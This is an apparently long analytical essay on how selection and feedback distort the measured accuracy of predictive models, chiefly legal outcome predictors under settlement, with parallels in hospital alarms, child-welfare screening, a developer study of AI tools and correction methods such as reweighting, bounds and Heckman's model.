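| Different disputes arise | Covariate shift, unless the new claims also differ in unrecorded ways | Yes |
| The same disputes end differently | Concept shift | Yes |
| Courts decide different disputes, and the choice depends only on recorded facts | Covariate shift among decided cases | For decided cases only |
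| Courts decide different disputes, and the choice depends only on who would win | Label shift among decided cases | For decided cases only |
| Courts decide different disputes, and the choice depends on both | Usually looks like concept shift | For decided cases only |

Label shift is fairly easy to correct. Suppose courts decide 5% of the disputes that plaintiffs would win and 20% of those they would lose, regardless of the forecast. Among the decided cases, plaintiffs given a 90% chance of winning win 69% of the time, those given 50% win 20% of the time, and those given 10% win 3% of the time. Dividing the odds in every forecast by four would correct them all. No such simple correction works for private information if it helps plaintiffs in some disputes and defendants in others.

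Some facts that predictors use are results of selection. Alexander points out that a lawyer's name may predict wins because the lawyer picks strong cases, not because of skill in court. If that lawyer starts using forecasts to choose cases, the link between name and result could change. This would be a concept shift even if the lawyer's skill and the law stayed the same.

### A change in the law that never happened

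Priest and Klein thought the law could change without affecting the win rate. Private information can also change the win rate while the law stays the same.

In the earlier example, it left courts with only 17 of the 400 disputes rated at 90%, and plaintiffs won nine of those (53%).

Suppose instead that nobody has private information, but a higher court has recognized a new defense that lowers plaintiffs' chance of winning to 53% in all 400 disputes. The parties settle without regard to who would win, courts again decide 17, and plaintiffs again win nine. An evaluator with only the recorded facts and the rulings would see the same data in both scenarios and would probably conclude each time that the law had changed. Yet plaintiffs would have won 360 of the 400 disputes under the old law and only about 212 under the new one.

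If the vendor mistakenly lowers its forecast to 53% when the law hasn't changed, a typical $100,000 claim will appear to be worth $53,000 before costs instead of $90,000.

Other evidence can sometimes separate the two explanations. If a new defense had appeared, judges would mention it in their opinions and settlement payments would fall. If the explanation were private information and the law had not changed, the plaintiffs who settled would still have won 92% of the time, so their payments should stay high. But most settlement amounts are confidential, and a predictor trained on court records would have only the rulings.

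### The retraining loop

Suppose the vendor accepts the 53% and retrains, so the new model gives the same 400 disputes a 53% chance of a plaintiff win. Both sides now treat them as even, and courts decide a fifth of them regardless of who would win. Plaintiffs win 72 of these 80 cases, or 90%. When the vendor retrains on these cases, the forecast returns to 90%.

| Round | Forecast | Decided cases | Plaintiff wins | Win rate |
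|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 17 | 9 | 53% |
| 2 | 53% | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 17 | 9 | 53% |

The forecast is self-defeating among the decided cases, even though the plaintiffs' real prospects have not changed. Perdomo and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Repeated retraining then produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

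Measured accuracy is also higher for the wrong model. Both models favor the plaintiff in all 400 disputes, so the model that correctly forecasts 90% is accurate in 53% of cases in round 1, and the model that incorrectly forecasts 53% is accurate in 90% of cases in round 2.

Real parties may respond more gradually. Suppose courts always decide 20% of the disputes that plaintiffs would lose, while the share they decide of those that plaintiffs would win falls linearly from 20% when the forecast is 53% to 2.5% when it is 90%. The forecast is then stable at about 78%. At that level, courts decide about 29 of the 360 disputes that plaintiffs would win and eight of the 40 they would lose. Plaintiffs therefore win about 78% of decided cases, so retraining would not change the forecast. The forecast matches the decided cases but is 12 points below the 90% of all 400 disputes that plaintiffs would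 win.

The vendor might never find this stable value. If it starts at 90% and replaces its forecast with the new win rate each time it retrains, the forecast alternates between 90% and 53%. A 37-point change in the forecast moves the observed win rate 37 points the other way, and the theorem requires a smaller response. Averaging the old forecast with the new win rate each time would work better, taking the forecast from 90% to 71%, 77% and then 78%.

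Full retraining also converges if the parties react less strongly. If courts still decided 10% of the disputes that plaintiffs would win when the forecast was 90%, retraining would move the forecast from 90% to 82%, then to 85%, and then to 84%, where it would stay. A weaker reaction brings the stable forecast closer to the truth, but some error remains as long as the parties' private information affects which disputes reach a ruling.

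A stable forecast may not exist if people act on a cutoff. Suppose the parties treat every forecast of 70% or more as a clear case and every lower one as even. Any forecast of at least 70% leads to a win rate of 53%, and any lower one leads to 90%, so no forecast matches the win rate it produces. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that such jumps occur whenever people decide by thresholds, as an insurer would if it settled every claim above a certain score.

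Farina and Perdomo solve this by choosing at random among several models. With the right mixture, no single model would have had a lower average error on the resulting cases. This kind of stability is always possible, however people respond. The vendor in the example could show 70% in some months and 69% in others, in proportions that bring the average win rate to about 70%. The forecasts would still be about 20 points too low for all 400 disputes.

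Stability could also take a very long time to reach. The number of deployments the method needs grows roughly as d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. Ignoring constant factors, a model with only 20 parameters would need about 90 deployments to come within 0.01 of stability. A social media company might manage that in a few years. A legal vendor has to wait for rulings, which can take years, as they did in Mexico City.

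Slow courts could make the swings smaller. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions of the theory in which only part of the population responds to the latest model at each step, so new data reflect several models at once. Litigation probably works like this, because this year's rulings come from disputes that the parties chose to fight at different times. If the vendor pooled the first two rounds, it would find 81 wins in 97 cases, or 84%. The pooled rate is closer to round 2's because courts decided more cases in that round.

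### Theory for hidden outcomes

The cutoff setup in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* is the extension closest to the problem of settlement. The paper proves that retraining a model only on outcomes above the cutoff can push it as far from the right answer as its design allows, even if its forecasts don't affect anyone's behavior.

The proof uses an example that can be restated in terms of legal claims. Suppose every claim would win, but only one in ten has a written contract. A very simple model can either give every claim a 50% chance or raise the forecast for claims with written contracts and lower it for the rest by the same amount. If the vendor could see every outcome, it would do best to give every claim 50%. But a law firm that accepts only claims rated above 50% sees outcomes only for claims with written contracts, all of which win. Retraining on the firm's records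 raises the forecast for those claims as high as the model permits and makes the others look nearly hopeless, although they would have won too.

The paper's remedy is to estimate a range for each unseen case's chance of success from similar cases with known outcomes, then train the model for the worst-case value in that range. The trained model stays within a limited distance of the stable model that full data would give. In a simulated lending test, this method came closer to the stable model than the alternatives did.

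The remedy would be much less reliable for lawsuits, because it assumes that cases with known outcomes are typical of others with the same recorded facts. That assumption fails in round 1 of the loop, where the win rate estimated from decided cases is 53% but the true rate is 90%, so a narrow range around 53% would exclude the true rate. In a theory of settlement, the chance of a ruling would need to depend on private information as well as on the score.

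A vendor that retrains on its own customers' cases may also overestimate how accurate its model is for everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, separate a model's effect on the sample used to train it from its effect on the wider population. In the worst case, people's responses make the forecasts more accurate in the sample but less accurate in the population. For example, a law firm might put little work into claims with low forecasts and lose most of them, so the predictor would look accurate in the firm's records. Other plaintiffs who saw the same low forecasts might prepare harder and win. Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting error if responses are continuous, but these limits become looser as more people respond.

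Forecasts can match results well without being useful, even if every outcome is visible. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that calibrated forecasts are always achievable, sometimes with the help of randomization, however the forecasts affect outcomes. But they may explain none of the variation in those outcomes. For example, if judges followed any forecast of 0% or 100% and otherwise tossed a coin, a predictor that always forecast 50% would be perfectly calibrated, and no other model would fit the resulting rulings better. It would still be useless, even though a predictor that forecast only 0% or 100% would always be right.

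### When the law itself responds

Over many years, forecasts could also change the law itself, which the retraining loop assumes is fixed. Alexander calls this risk "endogeneity", meaning that the law's inputs become the same as its outputs. A predictor trained on past rulings favors claims that resemble past winners. If lawyers accept only those claims, courts will rule only on them, and the next predictor will learn from those rulings. Judges in common law systems develop the law partly by deciding unusual cases, so Alexander considers some of what a model treats as noise useful to the legal system.

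A low forecast for a novel claim can discourage people from bringing it, and then no ruling can contradict the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner similarly compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from using such a model give no reason to doubt it.

Stiglitz's example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against racial segregation in schools. Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case, doubted that a majority of the Supreme Court would overrule *Plessy v. Ferguson*, which had allowed "separate but equal" facilities. Stiglitz thinks a predictive model would probably have forecast a loss. Marshall and his colleagues went ahead anyway, so Stiglitz expects heavy reliance on forecasts to slow legal change but not stop it.

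A calculation shows how large the slowdown could be. Suppose each suit that raises a certain novel argument has an independent 5% chance of establishing a new rule. If courts decide 20 such suits a year, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 64%. If forecasts discourage all but five of those suits, the chance falls to 23%.

Stiglitz is concerned about ordinary cases as well as landmark ones, because he thinks most legal change comes from ordinary cases in which a court distinguishes an earlier decision on a small point. Settlements reduce the number of these cases and of the written opinions that explain the law to everyone else. He cites a study by Samuel Issacharoff and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, which found that state courts were deciding fewer disputes over electronic consumer contracts and so had fewer chances to develop the law. The study supports the idea that law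 develops less when fewer disputes reach a ruling, but it isn't evidence about outcome predictors.

Judges may also defer to forecasts. In March 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts worried that ruling against a confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage." If judges did defer, forecasts would become self-fulfilling, and a vendor could report rising accuracy because its product had influenced the rulings.

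The process may partly correct itself. Stiglitz suggests that fewer and less informative rulings would make predictors worse. Parties would then misjudge their chances more often, more disputes would reach court, and the new rulings would improve the data again. He does not assume that the resulting balance would be healthy. Someone with a good but unusual claim could lose the chance to bring it long before the forecasts improved.

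Prediction also has benefits that a court system might want to keep. It can help people understand and meet their legal obligations, which prevents some disputes, and judges have more time for difficult cases when easy ones settle. Not all lawyers choose cases for profit, and civil rights groups and government agencies sometimes bring claims with poor odds to change the law. Alexander proposes that agencies study which claims private lawyers are abandoning and take on some of them. She also proposes that law firms never reject a client based on a forecast alone, and that developers train predictors more heavily on novel claims that succeeded. The extra training might encourage lawyers to keep bringing unusual claims, but it would make the forecasts too optimistic if most such claims still fail.

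### How courts might manage prediction

Courts control much of the information that predictors need, and Stiglitz argues that they could use this control to encourage some prediction without allowing too much. The mildest option is to change when the parties learn which judges will hear an appeal. The D.C. Circuit names the judges about two months before oral argument, and the Eighth Circuit about one month. The Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits wait until that morning. A court could announce the names earlier to encourage settlements, or later if it wants more cases to decide.

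Courts could also publish less about individual judges. Unsigned opinions make it harder for a model to learn how each judge reasons, and a ban on published dissents hides how each judge voted. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes only a single unsigned opinion, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court published no dissents until 1971. This would be a drastic change for American courts. Stiglitz acknowledges that anonymity may affect the decisions themselves as well as the forecasts. He also warns against confusing unsigned opinions with unexplained ones, because a court can leave out the author's name and still give full reasons.

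None of these measures would work everywhere. All the justices hear most Supreme Court cases together, so there is usually no panel to announce. In federal trial courts, products like Pre/Dicta can identify the judge long before any ruling on a motion.

The timing of when courts announce the judges' names could also create a selection effect. Parties to a D.C. Circuit appeal have about two months to settle after they find out, while those in the Fourth Circuit have almost no time. A predictor could therefore score differently in the two courts even if their judges were equally predictable. The difference would probably be small, since Jordan found that early announcement had only a modest effect on settlement.

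## The same selection problem in medicine, public services and AI testing

When the parties settle after seeing a forecast, nobody learns whether it was right. Hospitals face a related problem. If a model warns that a patient is about to go into septic shock (a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection) and doctors prevent it, the records show no shock, so the warning looks wrong. Child welfare offices and researchers who test AI tools have faced other versions of the problem.

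### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the medical version of this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). They argued that the more patients benefit from a model and the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will appear to get worse.

Suppose a model raises an alarm for 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, and so would 40 of the other 900. The model is therefore right about 920 patients, or 92%. Now suppose doctors treat everyone with an alarm and prevent half of the 60 deteriorations. Only 30 alarms now count as correct, so measured accuracy falls to 89%. A rule that never raised an alarm would be right 90% of the time without the extra treatment and 93% of the time with it. A hospital that judged the model by accuracy alone would therefore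 switch it off, even though the treatment its alarms prompted prevented 30 deteriorations.

An evaluator might try to avoid this by leaving out the treated patients. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, explain that this replaces one bias with another. Keeping the treated patients causes outcome bias, because treatment has changed some of their results. Dropping them causes selection bias, because doctors don't choose at random whom to treat. In the example, dropping them leaves only patients without an alarm:

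| Outcomes the evaluator uses | Patients | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| What would have happened without the alarms | 1,000 | 92% |
| What the records show for everyone | 1,000 | 89% |
| What the records show for untreated patients | 900 | 96% |

The 96% also reveals nothing about whether the alarms were right, because no patient with an alarm remains in the data.

The loss can grow when a hospital retrains its model on the altered records. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with records of about 130,000 intensive care patients in New York and Boston. In one simulation, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that a model had correctly predicted. After one round of retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, its specificity (the share of survivors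 for whom it raised no alarm) fell from 44% to 27%.

Those are large drops for so little treatment, and the prevented deaths probably don't explain all of them. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive, to represent patients whom doctors neglected because the model had rated them safe. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, treatment at this rate would prevent four or five deaths and neglect would add about four. The added deaths lower the model's score especially sharply because they occur among patients it rated low-risk.

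In the 2023 published version of *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues put the relative loss of specificity after one retraining at 9% to 39%. They also found that using one model can make the data for another less useful. They simulated warnings of acute kidney injury, which was linked to 404 of the 1,074 deaths in a mortality model's data. When doctors in the simulation acted successfully on half of the correct warnings, 185 of those 404 deaths disappeared from the data, and the mortality model's AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83. A legal equivalent might be software that helps companies write clearer contracts, which would prevent some of the disputes used to train a litigation predictor.

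Measured performance can also fall without retraining. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated a model that stayed equally good at predicting what would have happened without it. When the share of patients who received treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the model's measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that come true) by about 65%. Measured accuracy held steady for patients without an alarm, because the model affected treatment only through its alarms.

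A model may predict what will happen to a patient without treatment, or how a court will rule on a dispute. If the patient is treated or the dispute settles, nobody observes that outcome. Hospital records are more misleading because they contain the patient's outcome with treatment, which an evaluator can easily mistake for the missing one. Court records usually leave a visible gap, since a settled dispute never gets a verdict.

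Hospitals can also assign an intervention at random, which courts can't do with settlement because they can't forbid randomly chosen parties to settle. Chen and colleagues used data from a Michigan hospital that randomly assigned follow-up phone calls among 1,518 discharged patients, so researchers could test readmission forecasts on patients who didn't get a call.

### Harmful forecasts that look accurate

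Doctors' responses can also make a forecast come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it would have helped most.

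Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. If all of them receive radiotherapy, 60 in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive six months. A model that predicts that only the patients with slow-growing tumors will survive has an accuracy of 60% and an AUC of 0.60. If the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumors and only 20 of those patients survive, the 20 additional deaths alone raise the model's accuracy to 70% and its AUC to 0.71.

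In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects. In other cases, the AUC fell after a change that helped patients. Their proofs cover the simple case where doctors had previously treated everyone or no one and the model adds a single yes-or-no fact about the patient. The study used no patient data, so it shows that these results are possible but not how common they are.

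Retraining can make this kind of error worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital withholds ECMO and the patient dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model puts the chance for similar patients at zero, even if better machines could by then have saved some of them.

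In the earlier litigation example, retraining swung the forecast between 90% and 53%, which might at least have made the vendor suspicious, but in the ECMO example every new result agrees with the forecast. The same could happen in litigation when plaintiffs lose because a low forecast left them without a lawyer. However, a hospital records every death, while plaintiffs who give up leave no result to compare with the forecast.

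Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for choosing treatments. If its forecasts still match the results, either doctors are treating the same patients as before or the change in treatment made no difference.

This conclusion doesn't carry over to litigation. In the earlier example, parties settled most clear disputes, which left courts with 120 fewer cases to decide, yet plaintiffs still won nine in ten of the decided cases rated at 90%. A medical forecast helps patients by changing the outcome it predicts, but a legal forecast can be useful because it makes a ruling unnecessary. Steady calibration could therefore be compatible with a legal predictor that works well, even though it would be a bad sign for a model meant to guide treatment.

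### Evidence from working health services

Measurements from real hospitals are harder to interpret than simulations. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses two studies of sepsis warnings in use. In one, the in-hospital death rate was 18.7% lower in relative terms among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. The other compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced a warning system and found a 17% relative reduction.

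An effect of that size would noticeably change a model's measured calibration. If 30% of a group of patients would have died without the warnings, a 17% reduction would lower that to about 25%, and a correct forecast of 30% would look too high.

But the first study doesn't show that the warnings saved lives. Staff may respond faster to people who are more obviously ill, or on shifts with more nurses, and both affect who survives. For the same reason, an evaluator can't treat patients whose alerts went unanswered as a fair sample of what happens without treatment, or disputes in which the parties ignored a forecast as a fair sample of what happens without one.

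Measured accuracy doesn't always fall. Since 2006, family doctors in Scotland have had access to scores that predict emergency hospital admissions. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) fitted a new model to data from around 2014 and tested it at five dates between May 2015 and May 2017. They found no statistically significant decline in accuracy.

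This is weaker evidence against feedback than it seems. Doctors never saw the test model's scores, but they had access to an older version throughout the period. If they were already preventing some admissions in 2014, both the training data and the test data would reflect that. The model could remain stable while underestimating how many admissions there would be without any scores.

Forecasts in South Wales seem to have increased the emergency hospital admissions they were meant to prevent. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* describes a randomized trial that gave staff in general practices a score for each patient's risk of emergency admission during the following year. Trainers recommended that practices review patients at medium to high risk and try to keep them out of the hospital. Emergency admissions went up, according to *Emergency admission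 Predictive RIsk Stratification Models*, the plan for a follow-up study in England. If the extra admissions were mainly among patients with high scores, they would have made the tool look more accurate even though it had failed to reduce admissions. This result is a reason not to assume that legal forecasts will reduce trials just because their sellers expect them to.

### Child welfare and school warnings

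Staff who answer reports of suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate each one. Since August 2016, they have had a computer-generated risk score to help them decide. Before that, they declined to investigate 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

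An investigation may lead a judge to remove the child from home. Without one, the county may learn about the child again only if someone makes another report. The tool's first version therefore made two forecasts, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). It estimated the risk that the child would be placed outside the home within two years if the county investigated, and the risk of a new report within two years if it didn't. Staff saw the higher of the two scores.

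The department described a weakness of forecasting new reports in its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), an account of the second version. New reports were less strongly linked to serious abuse and neglect, the harm the county most wanted to prevent. A neighbor may report a safe family twice, while nobody notices a child in danger. By 2024 the tool predicted whether a judge would order the child's removal within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Removal is a more serious outcome, but it still depends on whether the county looks into the family.

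In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) had to use two standards to judge whether staff made better decisions with the tool. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months.

The second standard can easily overstate the staff's accuracy. Suppose the county doesn't investigate the families of 100 children, ten of whom are in danger, and people report only four of those ten again within two months. If nobody reports any of the safe children again, measured accuracy is 96%, although the county was right about only 90 of the children.

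The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that the tool did not increase the share of children the county investigated, but seems to have changed which children it investigated. The county had decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of any change in results among investigated children comes from better decisions and how much from the different mix of children.

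The department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023) found that judges removed fewer children after investigations, in every risk group. For child protective service referrals, a separate category from the general referrals that the tool scores, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant. The evaluators took the decline in removals as a sign that the tool may have helped, along with the county's related changes in policy and practice.

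These evaluations measured the staff's decisions and the children's later outcomes, not how much the tool's accuracy changed. But a drop in removals should affect the tool's measured accuracy. If 40% of children with a certain score used to be removed and 30% are now, the old forecast will look too high. The records can't show whether the children are safer or the authorities have become more reluctant to remove them.

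As with settlement, people's decisions here determine which outcomes the records contain. One difference is that a county office can keep watching a family it didn't investigate, while most settlements end the dispute for good. Another is that the county's earlier inconsistency let researchers see what happened to some high-risk children without an investigation. If staff follow the scores more closely, researchers will have fewer such cases for comparison.

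Wisconsin's school dropout warnings show how poor records can hide the effect of a forecast. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools a risk score for each student in grades 6 to 9. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no firm guidance on how to respond and didn't systematically record what they did. If a student with a high risk score graduated, the score may have been wrong or a teacher may have helped. Litigation usually has the opposite gap, since the court record often shows that the parties settled but never who would have won.

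### Developers who kept tasks back

Selection can distort a test of AI even when the AI makes no forecast. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found in early 2025 that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It began a larger study that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

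In a survey that METR (2026) reported in February, 30% to 50% of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to join the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

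Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, and 4% less for the new recruits. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. METR believes that AI probably saved more time than estimated, because the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected it to help most.

We can't tell from the study how much more, but an invented example shows what is possible. Suppose 100 tasks would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on 70 of them and six hours on the other 30, reducing the total time by 25%. If developers hold back half of the 30 tasks where AI helps most, the measured reduction is about 19%. If they hold back all 30, it is 10%.

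Random assignment can't correct this, because developers chose their tasks before METR assigned them. It allows a fair comparison only among the submitted tasks, and that comparison becomes less fair if developers abandon some of them afterward. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI for it, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR is therefore changing the study. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that developers don't choose. Another option is to have each developer do either all their tasks with AI or all without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

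This example is the closest to settlement. A task that a developer holds back has no measured completion time, just as a settled dispute has no verdict, and in both cases people chose based on what they expected to happen. But METR knows the likely direction of its error, whereas settlements can push a predictor's measured accuracy up or down. METR can also pay developers to do the missing tasks. Paying people to go to trial when they would rather settle would cost far more and be hard to justify.

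### When AI takes the easy cases

Some of METR's developers said they chose different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents, to make use of what AI does well. An organization could divide work this way on purpose, giving the easy items to AI and the hard ones to people. Comparing the accuracy of AI and people would then be misleading.

Suppose a benefits office receives 800 easy applications and 200 hard ones. Human reviewers decide 98% of the easy applications and 75% of the hard ones correctly, while AI gets 97% and 60% right. When the reviewers decide every application, their accuracy is 93.4%. If AI takes over the easy applications, its measured accuracy is 97% and the reviewers' falls to 75%. A manager might conclude that AI is much better at the job, although the reviewers are better at both kinds of application.

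The division of work may still be sensible, since overall accuracy falls only to 92.6% and the reviewers have 80% less to do. But it would be a mistake to use the two accuracy figures to decide who should handle the hard applications. If AI took those over as well, overall accuracy would drop to 89.6%.

The office can ask people to recheck some of the AI's decisions, but a case that settles has no verdict to recheck. Judges could still face the same unfair comparison as the reviewers. If forecasts led parties to settle most clear disputes, appeals courts might overturn a larger share of the remaining rulings, even if the judges were as careful as before.

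## Methods for estimating accuracy under selection

Evaluators can correct for selection by adjusting the decided cases or by learning more about the disputes that never reached a ruling. The earlier example of 1,000 disputes can test these methods because we know the predictor's accuracy across all of them is 82%. When the parties settle most clear disputes, courts decide 80 cases and the predictor is right in 56 (70%). When one party knows that a forecast is wrong, courts decide 74 cases and the predictor is right in 38 (51%). A good method should recover 82% from either set of rulings.

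### Reweighting decided cases

In inverse-probability weighting, the evaluator groups disputes by score, finds the share of each group that courts decided, and gives each decided case a weight of one divided by that share. If courts decided one in 20 disputes in a group, each decided case counts as 20 disputes.

When the parties settle most clear disputes, courts decide 5% of the clear ones and 20% of the even ones, so the weights are 20 and 5. The predictor was right in 36 of the clear decided cases and 20 of the even ones:

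(36 × 20 + 20 × 5) / 1,000 = 82%

With private knowledge, courts decide 34 of the 800 clear disputes, so the weight is 800/34, or about 23.5. The predictor was right in only 18 of those 34:

(18 × 23.5 + 20 × 5) / 1,000 ≈ 52%

The correction hardly helps in the second calculation because it gives right and wrong forecasts the same weight. Courts had decided 2.5% of the clear disputes that the predictor got right and 20% of those it got wrong. Weights of 40 and 5 would restore the 82%, but the evaluator would have to know what the parties knew to calculate them. Schubert and colleagues got a similar result when they trained models on simulated medical tests. Weights based on the recorded data changed nothing, while weights that also used the hidden reason for testing raised the AUC to 0.64.

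Even when weighting works, it can be imprecise. Each clear case in the first calculation represents 20 disputes, so a few unusual rulings can change the estimate a lot. The estimate's standard error is about four percentage points.

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), on safety models in drug discovery, lists three conditions for this kind of correction. The evaluator must know or be able to estimate each case's chance of being observed. Among cases with the same recorded facts, that chance must not depend on the outcome. And every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. This last condition would fail if the parties settled all 400 disputes rated at 90%, because the evaluator would have no decided cases at that rating to weight and would need evidence from elsewhere.

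A more elaborate method adds a second model, which estimates how often the predictor is wrong in each kind of case. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) use this method to estimate how well a model will work in a new place when past decisions determined which outcomes anyone saw. They tested it with real intensive care records and simulated outcomes, so they knew the true error. In three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original one, its estimates were less biased than those from methods that corrected only for the difference in patients or only for the unseen outcomes.

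Estimates of this type are called doubly robust because, under standard conditions, they remain reliable if either the weights or the second model is right. This doesn't help with private knowledge, because the weights and the second model both rely on the same recorded facts. In the example, the second model would estimate from the 34 clear rulings that the predictor is right 53% of the time, and the combined estimate would still be 52%. When Ulichney and Coston let a hidden variable affect both the outcomes and who was observed, every method they tested became more biased as that variable's influence grew.

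Evaluators rarely learn how much of the bias they have removed. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) is an exception. It concerns tests of whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Scoring only the questions the model answered correctly creates a selection effect, but the researchers also had results for the other questions, so they could compare corrected estimates with the true rate of 50.7%. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps gave 56.4%, which closed only 23% of the gap between the selected and true rates. A more flexible version closed 34%.

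Weighting by score also requires the scores of disputes that settled, which a vendor may have but an outsider usually doesn't. An outsider might instead use raking, one of the methods compared in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026). Raking adjusts the weights until the sample matches known totals, such as published counts of claims by type. Matching those counts can correct for a shortage of contract cases among the rulings, but not for a shortage of easy contract cases.

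### Bounds

An evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest possible accuracy without assuming anything about the missing outcomes. Suppose courts decided 80 of 1,000 disputes and the predictor was right in 56 of those. Its accuracy across all 1,000 is between 5.6% (56/1,000), if it would have been wrong in the other 920, and 97.6% (976/1,000), if it would have been right in all of them.

This range certainly contains the true figure, but it is too wide to help anyone choose a product. Each additional outcome the evaluator finds narrows it by only 0.1 percentage points. The calculation also requires a count of all disputes, including those that ended before anyone sued.

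The range can narrow considerably if we make the mild assumption that, among disputes with the same score, the odds that the forecast is right differ by at most a factor of two between decided and undecided disputes. When the parties settle most clear disputes, accuracy must then lie between 73% and 88%. When the parties have private knowledge, the same assumption gives a range of 37% to 68%, which excludes the true accuracy of 82% because the odds in that example differ by a factor of almost ten among clear disputes. Allowing for a factor of ten gives a range of 13% to 89%, which includes the true accuracy but is too wide to be very useful.

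An evaluator can still learn something by reporting several such ranges. If a product looks acceptable only when the factor is below 1.5, a buyer should ask why the settled disputes would be so similar to the decided ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such bounds for the risk of unusually large losses, which might interest a litigation funder. It also shows how to rank the missing outcomes by how much each would narrow the range relative to the cost of obtaining it.

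### Models of why disputes settle

Another approach is to estimate the selection itself. In the private-knowledge example, the predictor was right in 18 of the clear decided cases and wrong in 16. If a model correctly estimates that a dispute is eight times as likely to reach a ruling when the forecast is wrong, the odds of a right forecast among all clear disputes are 18/16 × 8, or 9 to 1. Accuracy across the 1,000 disputes is then 82%. An estimate of four would instead give 75%, and an estimate of 16 would give 86%. The rulings alone don't show which ratio is right.

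The economist James Heckman's 1979 correction gets this missing information from two equations, one for whether a case is observed and one for its result. Unrecorded facts may affect both. The analyst fits the first equation to settled and decided disputes together, then calculates a number for each decided case:

λ = φ(s)/Φ(s)

Here s is the case's score in the first equation, φ(s) is the height of the standard bell curve at s, and Φ(s) is the area under that curve to the left of s. A case that was unlikely to reach a ruling has a large λ (lambda). The analyst adds λ to the second equation as if it were another fact about the case, and the coefficient on λ shows how strongly the unrecorded facts connect selection with results. Heckman's original method suits results such as the size of an award, but later versions handle wins and losses.

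The method assumes that the unrecorded influences on the two equations follow a joint normal distribution. To avoid relying heavily on that assumption, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether a dispute settles but not who would win. The length of the wait for a trial date might qualify, unless witnesses' memories fade during the wait, which could affect who wins.

Heckman's correction needs data on settled disputes, which researchers who work from published court opinions rarely have. Hylton and Kim (2023), in *Trial Selection and Estimating Damages Equations*, propose a method that uses appeal decisions alone. They assume that an appeal goes ahead only if the award at stake, v, is large enough:

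v > (Cp + Cd)/(Pp − Pd)

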